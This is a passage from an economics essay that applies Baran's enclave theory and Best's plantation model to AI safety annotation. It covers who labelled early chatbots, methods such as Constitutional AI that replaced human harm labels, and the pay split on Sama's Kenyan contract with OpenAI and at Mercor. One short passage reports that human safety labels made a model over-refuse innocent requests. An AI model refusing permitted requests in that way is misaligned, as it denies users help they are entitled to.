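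Singer drew a milder conclusion than Baran. More than thirty years later, he said he had always thought both sides were likely to gain from trade, and had questioned only how they would divide the gains. He called his position "a compromise between laisser-faire and exploitation". They also disagreed about prices. Singer's work for the United Nations suggested that by the Second World War a given quantity of raw materials bought only about 60% of the manufactured goods it had bought in the late nineteenth century. Baran thought this mattered less where foreigners owned the mines, since a fall in copper prices would mainly hurt foreign shareholders.

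Baran said little about skills. He mentioned know-how when he set out the defence, but his reply was almost entirely about railways, ports and power stations. He came closest to addressing skills when he observed that local workers mostly did jobs that needed little or no skill. This may have been fair for a tin mine in 1950, but it isn't a general reason why a foreign employer couldn't teach people something they later used elsewhere.

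### What governments did with the money

To answer the claim about taxes, Baran divided the governments of poor countries into three types: colonial, comprador and "New Deal".

Colonial administrations still ruled most of Africa and parts of Asia. They had announced ten-year development plans, but according to Baran, railways, ports, power stations and similar facilities that raw-material companies needed accounted for over three quarters of the planned spending in French territories, about two thirds in Belgian ones and half in British ones. Between 1945 and 1951 Britain's colonies also built up balances of about £1 billion in London, so some of the poorest people in the world were lending to one of the richest countries.

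A comprador is a local merchant, manager or official whose income or power depends on serving foreign business. Baran called a government comprador if it ran a formally independent country on behalf of foreign powers, and he put the governments of most poor countries in this group. The oil states are his strongest evidence because they received so much money. Kuwait, with fewer than 200,000 people, took in about $220 million in 1954. That was more than $1,100 per person, while income per head was around $50. A third of the money went to the sheikh's private treasury and a third into foreign securities. The rest paid for public works, including a modernised port, a desalination plant and a palace. Saudi Arabia received $260 million in the same year. It spent nearly 35% of its public budget on the military, and in 1953–54 it set aside 5.3% for education, health and social services.

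Baran claimed that Kuwait had used none of its oil money to raise productivity or living standards. This claim is overstated by his own definitions. A plant that produces fresh water is an investment, and the foreign securities were savings, even if they financed nothing in Kuwait.

Baran also estimated how much income the Middle East had missed. Six oil-producing areas with 30 million people had received $3 billion between 1946 and 1954. If $3 of capital added $1 to yearly output, as in the United States, investing the full $3 billion would have raised their income by $1 billion a year, or about 50% of what they earned outside the oil industry. This assumes that governments could have found $3 billion worth of projects as productive as American ones. Baran expected poor countries to do at least as well, because they could buy the latest equipment and, with sensible planning, keep it fully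 in use.

Baran argued that the oil companies could not be judged separately from the sheikhs' governments, because foreign powers gave the rulers money, weapons and diplomatic support, and the rulers protected the companies in return. Much of his argument depends on this claim, since a defender of the companies could otherwise reply that they had paid the money and the sheikhs had wasted it. The claim is strong where a foreign power had installed a ruler or kept him in office, but much weaker where local landowners would have governed in the same way without foreign help.

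The "New Deal" governments, named after Franklin Roosevelt's reforms in the United States, were mainly those of India, Indonesia and Burma. Broad independence movements had brought them to power, and Baran accepted that they meant well. But India's ruling party included both landowners and people who wanted to take their land, and it avoided choosing between them. Its first five-year plan called for spending little more than 5% of national income, although Baran thought the country could invest 15% without the poor consuming less.

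India fits the enclave argument poorly. It was no longer a colony, its government wasn't comprador, and payments to foreign investors took only 5% of its foreign currency earnings. Yet by Baran's own account it was growing far too slowly, because landlords, moneylenders and businesses consumed most of the surplus. Foreign companies were therefore only one cause of the stagnation he described, and apparently not the main one in India.

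### The plantation economy

The Caribbean economists Lloyd Best and Kari Levitt developed a model that covers the plantation better than Baran's figures do. As Lloyd Best, in *Outlines of a Model of Pure Plantation Economy* (1968), set it out, a dominant country (the metropole) trades with a dependent one (the hinterland) under five rules:

- Each metropole has an exclusive sphere of influence, which limits whom its hinterlands can trade with.
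- The hinterland does only the simplest work, either producing raw materials and roughly processing them or assembling finished parts. The metropole does everything in between and gets most of the value added. Best called this the Muscovado Bias, after the unrefined sugar that the colonies shipped to refineries in Europe.
- The hinterland uses the metropole's banks, and its currency converts freely into the metropole's at a fixed rate.
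- Merchants and ships from the metropole handle its trade.
- Its producers sell in the metropole's market on terms that the metropole grants them.

In the pure form of the model, which resembles the sugar islands under slavery, each plantation is almost a society of its own. It grows one crop, imports nearly everything else and settles its accounts through an overseas trading company. When sugar prices are high, landowners, planters and merchants divide a large surplus and spend much of it in Europe or on European luxuries. Growing more sugar therefore brings more orders to European workshops and to the North American settlers who sell the islands food, but creates very little new business on the islands.

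The old plantations then decline as the soil wears out, the price of slaves rises and new plantations elsewhere push down the price of sugar. The planters can't move into refining, because the rules reserve it for the metropole, so they borrow. The merchants lend against the old estates but put their new money into fresh land, and competition from the new plantations then ruins the borrowers. After emancipation, planters protected their supply of cheap labour by using their political influence to limit former slaves' access to land, credit and schooling. They had an interest in keeping the rest of the economy backward, much as Baran's coalition did.

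Ownership matters less in this model than in Baran's. A planter might live on the island and own his estate outright, but the merchant overseas would still supply the finance, arrange the shipping and find the buyers. Best notes that this position secured the merchant his share "whatever the state of trade". A later case combined ownership with control of the trade. Beckford points out that the British refiner Tate and Lyle owned the largest raw sugar producer in the West Indies. When raw sugar became cheaper, the parent company made more from refining it, so the estates went on growing cane on land that might have been worth more under another crop. Foreigners can control an industry without owning its workplaces, and an account of data labelling has to allow for this because some vendors are local firms with foreign clients.

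### Seven conditions

Baran never listed his premises, but his argument applies in full only to an industry that meets seven conditions. If an industry meets only the first three below, surplus leaves the country, but a capable government could still tax and invest enough of the remainder for the country to develop. The next three are the reasons this doesn't happen. The last is needed to show that the industry makes the country poorer than it would otherwise have been, because without it the country has gained little but given up nothing.

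1. Foreigners control something that production can't do without. For Baran this was usually land or mineral deposits. It could also be finance, technology or access to customers.
2. The local share is small. None of Baran's wage figures is above 25% of receipts, but a fair test also has to count local purchases and payments to the state.
3. Most of the remaining surplus goes abroad. Money that a company spends on imported supplies also leaves the country, but it's a cost and doesn't count as transferred surplus.
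4. What stays goes mainly to groups that don't invest it productively, such as landowners who spend it on luxuries or officials who spend it on an army.
5. The industry has few linkages, meaning that it leads to little further local investment or production through what it buys, sells or teaches.
6. Local rulers and merchants have a stake in the arrangement and use their influence to protect it. Earning money from a foreign company isn't enough to meet this condition.
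7. The industry uses up something the country can't replace, as an oil field does, or displaces a better alternative. In the Gambia, for example, peanuts grown for export took the place of food crops.

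## How far AI safety training relies on annotators in low-wage countries

Venezuela could claim half of the oil companies' profits partly because the companies couldn't get its oil anywhere else. Host countries have similar bargaining power over annotation only if AI developers need their workers. The claim that AI safety depends on these workers can mean that developers built their early systems with this labour, use a lot of it now, or couldn't do without it. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

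### Who labelled the early systems

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a screening test to choose the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers mostly chose people who agreed with OpenAI's own labels at least 75% of the time. They also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about, so that the team would cover a broad range.

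Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The percentages for nationality fit 18 replies, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 18 were neither American nor Canadian. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a degree. The survey covered less than half of the team and recorded nationality rather than residence, so some of the Filipinos may have lived in California. It is still good evidence that people from low-wage countries helped build a forerunner of ChatGPT.

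OpenAI's filter for abusive text, which was trained on labels from Nairobi, is a clearer case of safety annotation in a low-wage country than its InstructGPT model. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told the labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed this order only for the final tests. The labellers' judgements about harm therefore served mainly to measure the finished model.

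Human feedback training began with a less international workforce. InstructGPT followed the method of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose surveyed labellers were more likely to be White and American than InstructGPT's.

Anthropic built its first helpful and harmless chatbot mostly with American labour. Bai and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and these workers produced about 80% of the data. The rest came from people hired on the freelance site Upwork, some of whom may have lived elsewhere. Anthropic had also tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce, but spot checks found the quality "considerably lower". Anthropic vetted its American workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. If it judged the international workers in the same way, it was largely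 testing their written English, which is a poor guide to whether someone can recognise a harmful answer.

Americans probably produced an even larger share of the harm labels than of the other labels. Anthropic gave much of its red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful replies, to a wider group of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 324 crowdworkers, all in the United States, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. A later red-teaming study, *STAR* (2024), also used only US residents, who spent about half of their 3,236 hours attacking models and half labelling the results.

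These studies may misrepresent the industry, because researchers usually describe their participants in their papers, but companies rarely describe the workers on their commercial contracts. Most of the public details about the Nairobi contract come from a journalist. Similar contracts could have existed elsewhere without appearing in the research literature.

### How models replaced human labels for harm

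In December 2022 Anthropic published a method that used no human labels for harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described it in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a chatbot that had learned only to be helpful, and they wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles about harm. The training then went as follows:

1. The chatbot answers a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
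2. An automatic instruction, based on a randomly chosen principle, tells the chatbot to criticise its answer and rewrite it. This happens four times for each prompt.
3. A new model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle, and estimates the probability that each is the better one. These probabilities take the place of a crowdworker's choice.
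5. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

People therefore still supplied about 43% of the comparisons, but none of those about harm.

Crowdworkers judged the chatbot trained with machine-made harm labels to be less harmful than one trained with human labels. The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because crowdworkers on the earlier project had tended to reward evasive replies. The older chatbot had therefore learned to refuse without explanation. For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. Part of the improvement may have come from these better instructions, and new human labels collected under them might have done as well. Even if machine-made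 labels were only as good as human ones, they would still be attractive because they were quicker to produce.

OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem with their own annotators. Some of them, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would have been useless to people in other regions. Correcting a mistake like this often means paying for new labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead split OpenAI's policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula turns the estimates into a reward:

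total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. Suppose an apology has a weight of 1 and judgemental language a weight of −2. A refusal that certainly apologises gains 0.8 if it has a 10% chance of being judgemental, and loses 0.8 if that chance is 90%. The researchers set the real weights using examples that a model had written, so they could change the chatbot's behaviour by editing the rules and running the process again.

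Mu and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and is low if either one is low. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training with human labels. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so adding the human safety labels lowered the score, apparently because they made the model refuse too many innocent requests. The test covered one set of labels under a simplified policy, so it doesn't show that human labels always have this effect. The smallest grader judged only 44% of the statements correctly, while the largest judged 94% correctly, so developers could replace annotators in this way only once they had good enough models.

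OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, to apply safety policies. A model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes out how the policy applies and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developer keeps the best ones. The model in training learns from these to reason the same way without being shown the policy, and then improves through reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the first method to align reasoning models with curated chains of thought, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods. Other researchers have since built similar training sets, in one case with reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

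All three methods still need people, but they need far fewer of them to judge harm.

| Method | Work for the developer's specialists | Work for a large group of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles and some worked examples | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harm, and tests of the finished models |
| Rule-based rewards | Detailed policies and labels for 518 answers | Rankings of answers for helpfulness and examples of helpful conversations |
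| Deliberative alignment | Safety policies | Harmful prompts, though public collections can supply some of these |

The researchers labelled the 518 answers themselves. By comparison, an earlier rule-based system called Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 conversations with human annotations.

Human labels for harm can still enter at an earlier stage. Rule-based rewards, for example, require a moderation model that can recognise unsafe requests, and somebody has to provide the examples it learns from. OpenAI had used the Nairobi labels to train an earlier moderation model. A company can therefore keep benefiting from labels for harm after it stops buying them.

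### What developers disclose now

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic reported that it hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", much the same jobs that its crowdworkers did in 2022. Anthropic requires the platforms to pay fairly and protect workers' wellbeing wherever the work takes place. But its account of these workers doesn't name any platforms or countries or give the number of people or hours, so there's no way to tell whether the workforce is still mostly American.

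Google has adopted guidelines on the ethical sourcing of data work, according to Silva, but like Amazon and Meta it refused in 2025 to name its annotation suppliers. Publicly known cases show that a good deal of work on chatbots happens in rich countries. Workers in the United States helped to train Google's Gemini through Appen and GlobalLogic, and workers in Dublin have done AI training for Meta through Covalen. These cases became public mainly because the workers complained, organised or went on strike. Workers who are easier to replace may be less willing to do so, and the public cases could therefore overstate rich countries' share of the work.

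To measure this reliance, outsiders would need to know how many hours of safety annotation each developer buys and where the annotators live. A list of vendors would help researchers and unions decide which companies to investigate, but it wouldn't show where the annotators live, since a single platform can recruit in dozens of countries.

### The move to expert annotators

Developers have also begun to pay for much more specialised judgement. An ordinary annotator can tell which of two letters reads better, but probably not which of two legal arguments would persuade a judge. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier now recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models for clients that include OpenAI and Meta. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more.

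Some safety work also needs experts. Someone without training in biology can recognise an abusive message but can't easily tell whether laboratory instructions would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's September system card includes both human-run and automated tests of biological and chemical risks.

A developer could move most of its budget to experts and still buy as many hours of work in low-wage countries such as Kenya, or even more. Suppose it buys 1,000 hours from experts at $150 an hour and 10,000 hours of ordinary annotation at $12.50 an hour, the rate OpenAI paid Sama. The experts account for 9% of the hours but 55% of the spending.

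It's also unclear how many of the experts live in rich countries. Most people who know American law or banking well probably live in the United States. But Outlier has advertised for experts in Malay, and the InstructGPT survey shows that developers could find graduates from Bangladesh and the Philippines years ago. If expert work spreads to such countries, their workers could earn much more from annotation than they do now, though probably few people would benefit.

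### What still goes to low-wage countries

Graphic material has the best-documented link to low-wage countries. According to Silva, Kenyan data workers were still reporting exposure to unsafe content while training AI models in 2024, about three years after OpenAI's contract in Nairobi began. The Kenyan labeller who outlined wounds in crime-scene photographs may not have been doing safety annotation, since a model can learn to recognise injuries for many purposes. The evidence shows that Kenyans have continued to label disturbing material, but not how much of it was used to make chatbots safer.

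The argument that safety training needs these annotators for languages other than English is based more on reasoning than on records. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, so its labellers' nationalities are weak evidence of demand for their first languages. But a developer that wants its chatbot to recognise a threat in Tagalog or an ethnic slur in Swahili needs someone who knows the language, and most of these people live in low-wage countries. The mistake with the suicide hotline also suggests that developers need people who know what help is available locally. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so the need remains. Models may be able to do some of this labelling, but someone who speaks the language still has to check it.

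Testing deployed chatbots also requires a lot of people. Silva reports that data workers increasingly check whether these chatbots give accurate information and avoid harmful content, such as instructions for violence or self-harm. Some of this testing probably happens in low-wage countries, as so much other annotation does, but she gives no figure. Other well-documented work in these countries has little to do with safety training. In 2025, for example, workers in the Philippines labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI.

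### How well each claim holds up

Low-wage labour helped to build OpenAI's early safety systems. Kenyan workers labelled text for its abuse filter, and people from the Philippines, Bangladesh and elsewhere ranked answers for InstructGPT, although that training was mostly for helpfulness. Anthropic's early labels for harm, by contrast, came mainly from people in the United States. There is too little public evidence to say whether Google relied on low-wage labour for its early safety systems.

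The claim that developers now use a lot of this labour for safety training is plausible but unproven. Low-wage countries clearly still supply a lot of annotation in general. But developers can now use models to make many of the judgements about harm that they once paid people to make, and they don't publish enough to show how much human work is left or who does it.

Developers could probably do without annotators in low-wage countries for most safety training in English. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's early chatbot, which the company trained with a mostly American workforce. Individual labellers also seem fairly easy to replace. OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had not passed its screening test or produced any training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. This suggests that OpenAI didn't need the original labellers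 in particular, but it doesn't show that workers in one country can replace those in another, because both groups came through the same vendors.

Cheap labour saves developers money, but safety training like Anthropic's constitutional method doesn't depend on it, because the labels would have been affordable at higher wages too. If people had made the method's 182,831 comparisons of harm at a rate of one a minute, the work would have taken about 3,050 hours. That would have cost around $38,000 at $12.50 an hour, or around $61,000 before fees at $20, the rate Anthropic paid its American red-teamers on Upwork. Even if each comparison had taken ten minutes, the difference between the two wage bills would have been only about $230,000, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

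One objection is that the models that now judge harm originally learned from people. Anthropic's constitutional method, for instance, began with a chatbot trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. This is a good reason to say that annotators contributed to later systems, and perhaps that developers owe them something. But their past work gives them little bargaining power, because a developer can reuse labels it has already bought, whereas a refinery needs new oil every day. Mu and colleagues point out that labels go out of date as policies and models change, but they treat this as a reason to rely more on AI feedback.

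Workers who know a language or a place that few people in rich countries know are the hardest to replace. Even they could lose some bargaining power if a developer accepted worse safety in Swahili than in English. A Kenyan government that demanded half of the profits from annotation would therefore be in a much weaker position than Venezuela's was in 1943.

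## How the price of a labelling contract is divided

Baran's argument about enclaves holds only if the local share is small and most of the remaining surplus goes abroad. Testing this on a labelling contract requires knowing what the client paid, what the workers received and where the difference went. Vendors seldom disclose all three. The contracts between OpenAI and Sama are the best available case for safety annotation, because a journalist has seen the price and the payslips.

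### What OpenAI paid and what the labellers earned

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labels to train its filter for abusive text. Perrigo reported from documents that the price was $12.50 an hour. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* confirms that price, also from documents, and describes it as a rate per worker.

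Most of the labellers were junior staff known as agents. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, and they received a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was explicit. An agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. The quality analysts who checked the agents' work could take home $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it declined to say which jobs paid the higher amounts.

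Sama and its workers also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. OpenAI paid $112.50 per shift. By the workers' figures, that was 45 to 75 cents per passage, of which an agent on $1.32 an hour earned 5 to 8 cents. By Sama's figure, it was $1.61 per passage, of which the agent earned 17 cents.

The contracts ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. Sama said it cancelled all its work for OpenAI because OpenAI had then added illegal categories to its instructions. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four Sama employees said their managers had given another reason, the bad publicity from Perrigo's earlier article about Sama's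 work for Facebook.

Some of the labellers lost their jobs. Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, which cut the pay of an agent on the basic salary by nearly 30%. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000.

### The comparison with Baran's mines

A Sama labeller who took home between $1.32 and $2 received 11% to 16% of the price OpenAI paid. Baran put the usual wage share in mines and oil fields at around 15% of receipts, which falls within that range.

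However, the two percentages measure different things. Baran compared a company's whole wage bill with its receipts, while the Sama figure compares one labeller's take-home pay with the price of an hour's work. The Sama figure leaves out income tax, which stays in Kenya, and the supervisors, offices and benefits that the $12.50 also had to cover. Much of that spending was probably local.

Sama didn't provide a breakdown, so any estimate of the local share depends on assumptions. The table gives a low and a high estimate for each hour OpenAI paid for.

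| | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labeller's pay before tax | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Quality analysts and team leaders | $0.40 | $1.50 |
| Benefits | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Premises, electricity, internet and local managers | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| **Total paid in Kenya** | **$2.60** | **$6.30** |
| **Local share of $12.50** | **21%** | **50%** |

The low estimate uses the bottom of CBS News's range for Kenyan annotators' pre-tax pay. It assumes one quality analyst on $2 an hour for every ten labellers, one team leader on $4 for every twenty, and benefits worth about 10% of pay. The high estimate assumes average pay of $2.50, which is generous because most of the labellers were agents. It also assumes one analyst on $3.60 for every four labellers, one team leader on $6 for every ten, and benefits worth 20% of pay. The amounts for premises and local managers are guesses.

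On these assumptions, between a fifth and a half of the price stayed in Kenya. The whole team's pay, the closest equivalent to Baran's wage share, comes to between 15% and 32%. The low estimate matches his average for mines, and the high one is above the highest share he reported, 25% for Bolivian tin.

Sama may also have paid its workers for more hours than it billed to OpenAI. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 pays for 12,000 hours, or about 330 for each of the roughly three dozen workers. That is less than two months of full-time work, but the project ran for about four months. Perhaps many of the workers spent part of their time on other projects, but if they all worked on this one full time, with 21 nine-hour shifts a month, they worked about 27,000 hours in total. Even at $1.32 an hour, their take-home pay would then have been about $36,000, or 24% of the price instead of 11%. In that case,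 the high estimate in the table would put Sama's costs in Kenya above what OpenAI paid, so it can't be right unless Sama lost money.

Sama's larger contract with Facebook, for content moderation, allows a rough check. It was worth $3.9 million, and some 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs when Sama decided not to renew it. Moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. If the contract covered one year, and 200 people worked 45 hours a week at that rate, their wages came to about $700,000, or 18% of the price. If it covered two years, wages came to 36%. These shares are similar to those for OpenAI's contracts, though they depend just as heavily on the assumptions.

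The rest of OpenAI's $12.50, between $6.20 and $9.90, had to cover Sama's software, San Francisco head office and search for clients, as well as any profit. Only the profit is transferred surplus. Since Sama is an American company, most of any profit probably went to the United States, as Baran's argument requires. But the profit can't be calculated from the price and the payslips. A 10% profit on the whole project would have been $15,000, and Sama may have made no profit on contracts it abandoned within months.

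### Vendors that pay out most of their revenue

Mercor, one of the platforms that recruit experts, divides its revenue very differently, paying about two thirds of it to contractors, according to a Chinese-language summary of its financial documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, based on the same documents, reports revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. The contractors' share of that would be about $410 million. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

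The company's gross margin supports this figure. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, which for Mercor are mostly payments to contractors. It was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so contractors received at most about 73% of revenue in 2025 and 67% in that quarter. Mercor expects the margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030, which would limit the contractors' share to 54% next year and 44% in 2030.

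A fall in contractors' share of Mercor's revenue wouldn't necessarily mean lower pay. Mercor is also moving into simulated workplaces, where AI models can practise tasks with less human feedback. If it sells more of this software, contractors' share will fall even if their hourly pay stays the same.

The third that Mercor keeps isn't all profit either. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Some of the spending on models presumably goes back to the developers who are Mercor's customers.

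The industry is also growing quickly. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. If two thirds still goes to contractors, they are receiving about $2 billion a year from this one company, more than the lowest estimate of the whole industry's size in 2024.

Probably not much of this money reaches low-wage countries. Mercor's experts can be very well paid. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys that rate. One hour at $400 costs as much as 200 hours at $2. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts worldwide. Each would have received about $82 if they had shared the first half's payments equally, so most of the money must go to a small part of the network.

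A vendor's overall wage share can be high even when its lowest-paid workers receive little of what clients pay for their work. Suppose a vendor bills 100 hours of legal work at $600 an hour and pays the lawyers $400 an hour. It also bills 1,000 hours of Kenyan labelling at $12 an hour and pays the labellers $3 an hour. The vendor pays out about 60% of its revenue in wages, but the Kenyan labellers receive only 25% of what clients pay for their work.

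The table compares the cases for which there is at least some evidence.

| Vendor and work | What is known | Workers' share of the price | Where the workers live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, text labels for OpenAI | $12.50 an hour from the client | 11–16% for one labeller after tax, perhaps 15–32% for the whole team before tax | Kenya |
| Sama, moderation for Facebook | $3.9 million contract, pay from $1.50 an hour | About 18% if the contract covered one year | Kenya |
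| Mercor, expert work | $614 million in six months | About two thirds | Worldwide, with no breakdown by country |
| Middlemen, video labels for Chinese firms | Pay from $5.42 a day | Unknown, because the price is unknown | Kenya |

Mercor's competitors Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI may pay out a different share. Secrecy makes comparisons difficult throughout the industry. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025) cites an investigation by the news site Rest of World that found big technology companies' contracts often restrict what outsourcing firms can say.

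### High wage shares and low wages

A labelling vendor mostly sells people's time, and on a platform the worker usually provides the computer and internet connection as well. Even very low wages should therefore make up a large part of a vendor's costs. Mercor's figures are closer to this pattern than Sama's.

Suppose a miner produces $40 worth of ore an hour and earns $6, while a labeller earns 45 cents an hour from a middleman who sells that hour's work for 60 cents. Wages are 15% of the value of the ore and 75% of the price of the labelling, yet the miner earns about 13 times as much as the labeller. If the middleman lives in the same country as the labeller and spends his 15 cents there, the local share of the labelling price is 100%.

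The local share can also rise without the host country gaining anything. If a client negotiates a price of $12.50 an hour down to $3 while the worker still earns $2, the worker's share of the price rises from 16% to 67%. The client benefits, but the worker is no better off and the vendor has less to spend on local rent and supervisors. In Baran's terms, surplus that used to leave the country as the vendor's profit might now leave it as an underpriced export.

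Starting a labelling company takes much less capital than opening a mine, so a vendor that charges far more than its costs should attract rivals. Where many qualified people want the work, these rivals have more reason to compete by lowering prices for clients than by raising workers' pay.

Labellers may have received so little of what OpenAI paid partly because Sama had to set up teams, supervision and counselling for a project that lasted only a few months. Sama may also have been able to charge more because few vendors wanted to handle such material. Higher overheads would increase the local share if Sama spent the extra money in Nairobi, whereas higher profit would probably have gone to California.

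Baran's condition that the local share is small therefore holds only for some contracts. It holds for OpenAI's contracts on the low estimate, where Kenya kept 21%. On the high estimate Kenya kept half, about the same share as Venezuela kept after it began taking half of the oil companies' profits. A platform that pays out two thirds of its price does not meet the condition if the workers live in the host country and the same split applies to them. A platform with no local office can thus leave a larger share in a country than an outsourcing firm that rents a building there.

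It is harder to say whether most of the remaining surplus goes abroad. It probably does when the vendor is foreign, because a Kenyan labeller has no claim on the profits of a company in San Francisco. But the vendor's profit may be a small part of the price, and much of the apparent markup can be spent on salaries, software and computing.

### What annotators earn now

The money a host country receives per hour of work matters to it at least as much as its share of the price. The best recent evidence on pay is for Kenya. The table converts monthly pay to an hourly rate by assuming a 45-hour week.

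| Workers | Pay | Hourly equivalent |
|---|---|---:|
| Kenya, video labellers for Chinese firms | as little as $5.42 for up to 12 hours | $0.45 |
| Kenya, women surveyed in 2026 | about $169 a month | $0.87 |
| Kenya, men surveyed in 2026 | about $202 a month | $1.04 |
| Kenya, Sama's minimum since August 2025 | $238 a month | $1.22 |
| Uganda, Sama's minimum in Gulu | $247 a month | $1.27 |
| Uganda, Sama's minimum in Kampala | $266 a month | $1.37 |
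| Britain, trainer at a Scale AI subsidiary | $15 an hour to start | $15 |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 an hour advertised | $400 |

The survey figures come from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a study with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The 57 people who completed the survey were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. They reported their previous month's earnings from their main platform or employer, so their total income may have been higher. Men earned about 19% more than women on average, but WageIndicator didn't adjust for hours worked.

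After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. It also compared their earnings with its "Living Tariff", an estimate of what self-employed people need to cover their living expenses and costs such as internet access and insurance. Two in ten of the men and none of the women earned that much, though some of those men had worked extremely long hours.

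The survey is small, and its respondents belong to an association that campaigns for better pay, so they may differ from other labellers. It also took place just after Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs, so earnings in a more normal month could have been higher.

The figures for Sama come from Fairwork (2025), a research project linked to the University of Oxford that scores companies on working conditions. In August 2025 Sama raised its minimum salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings a month. In shillings, that is 47% more than an agent's basic salary on the OpenAI project, but in dollars it is almost equal to that basic salary plus the bonus for explicit material.

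Sama says it sets its minimum pay with the Anker method, a standard way of calculating a living wage. Fairwork objected that Sama did not count dependants when calculating the cost of food, which is usually a poor household's largest expense. Workers in both countries said they lived "hand to mouth", and some relied on loans. Fairwork (2023) gave Sama five points out of ten, including both points for pay, but in 2025 it gave three and withheld the point for a living wage.

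Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or survey the whole workforce, so the researchers interviewed 32 current and recent workers, found mainly through unions, other organisations and social media. Fairwork doesn't treat this group as representative, and the interviews can't show how many of Sama's more than 3,000 Kenyan workers need loans. The minimum salary figures don't depend on the interviews.

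The lowest pay in the table is for work outside formal companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarises an investigation by Rest of World into Kenyans who label video for Chinese AI companies. Middlemen recruit them through online forms, organise them in WhatsApp groups and pay them by mobile phone. The workers have no contracts and often don't know which company they are working for. They can be given up to 26,000 clips a day, which leaves less than two seconds per clip in a 12-hour day. Someone who earns $5.42 for that makes about 21 cents per thousand clips. This rate seems plausible, because Ephantus Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association told WageIndicator about a platform that offered 30 cents for a thousand tasks.

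Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes highly educated young people in Cameroon who label data for international platforms for very low pay. A student it calls Boris works in the evenings at an internet café in the capital, Yaoundé. If he pays for his time there, the fee goes to a local business but comes out of his earnings. Adding the fee to his full pay when estimating the local share would therefore count the same money twice.

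Hourly pay can be low in rich countries too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Britain who trained chatbots for a subsidiary of Scale AI, starting at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage. Even so, he earned about as much in an hour as a Kenyan labeller on Sama's minimum salary now earns in 12 hours.

### Unpaid waiting and rejected work

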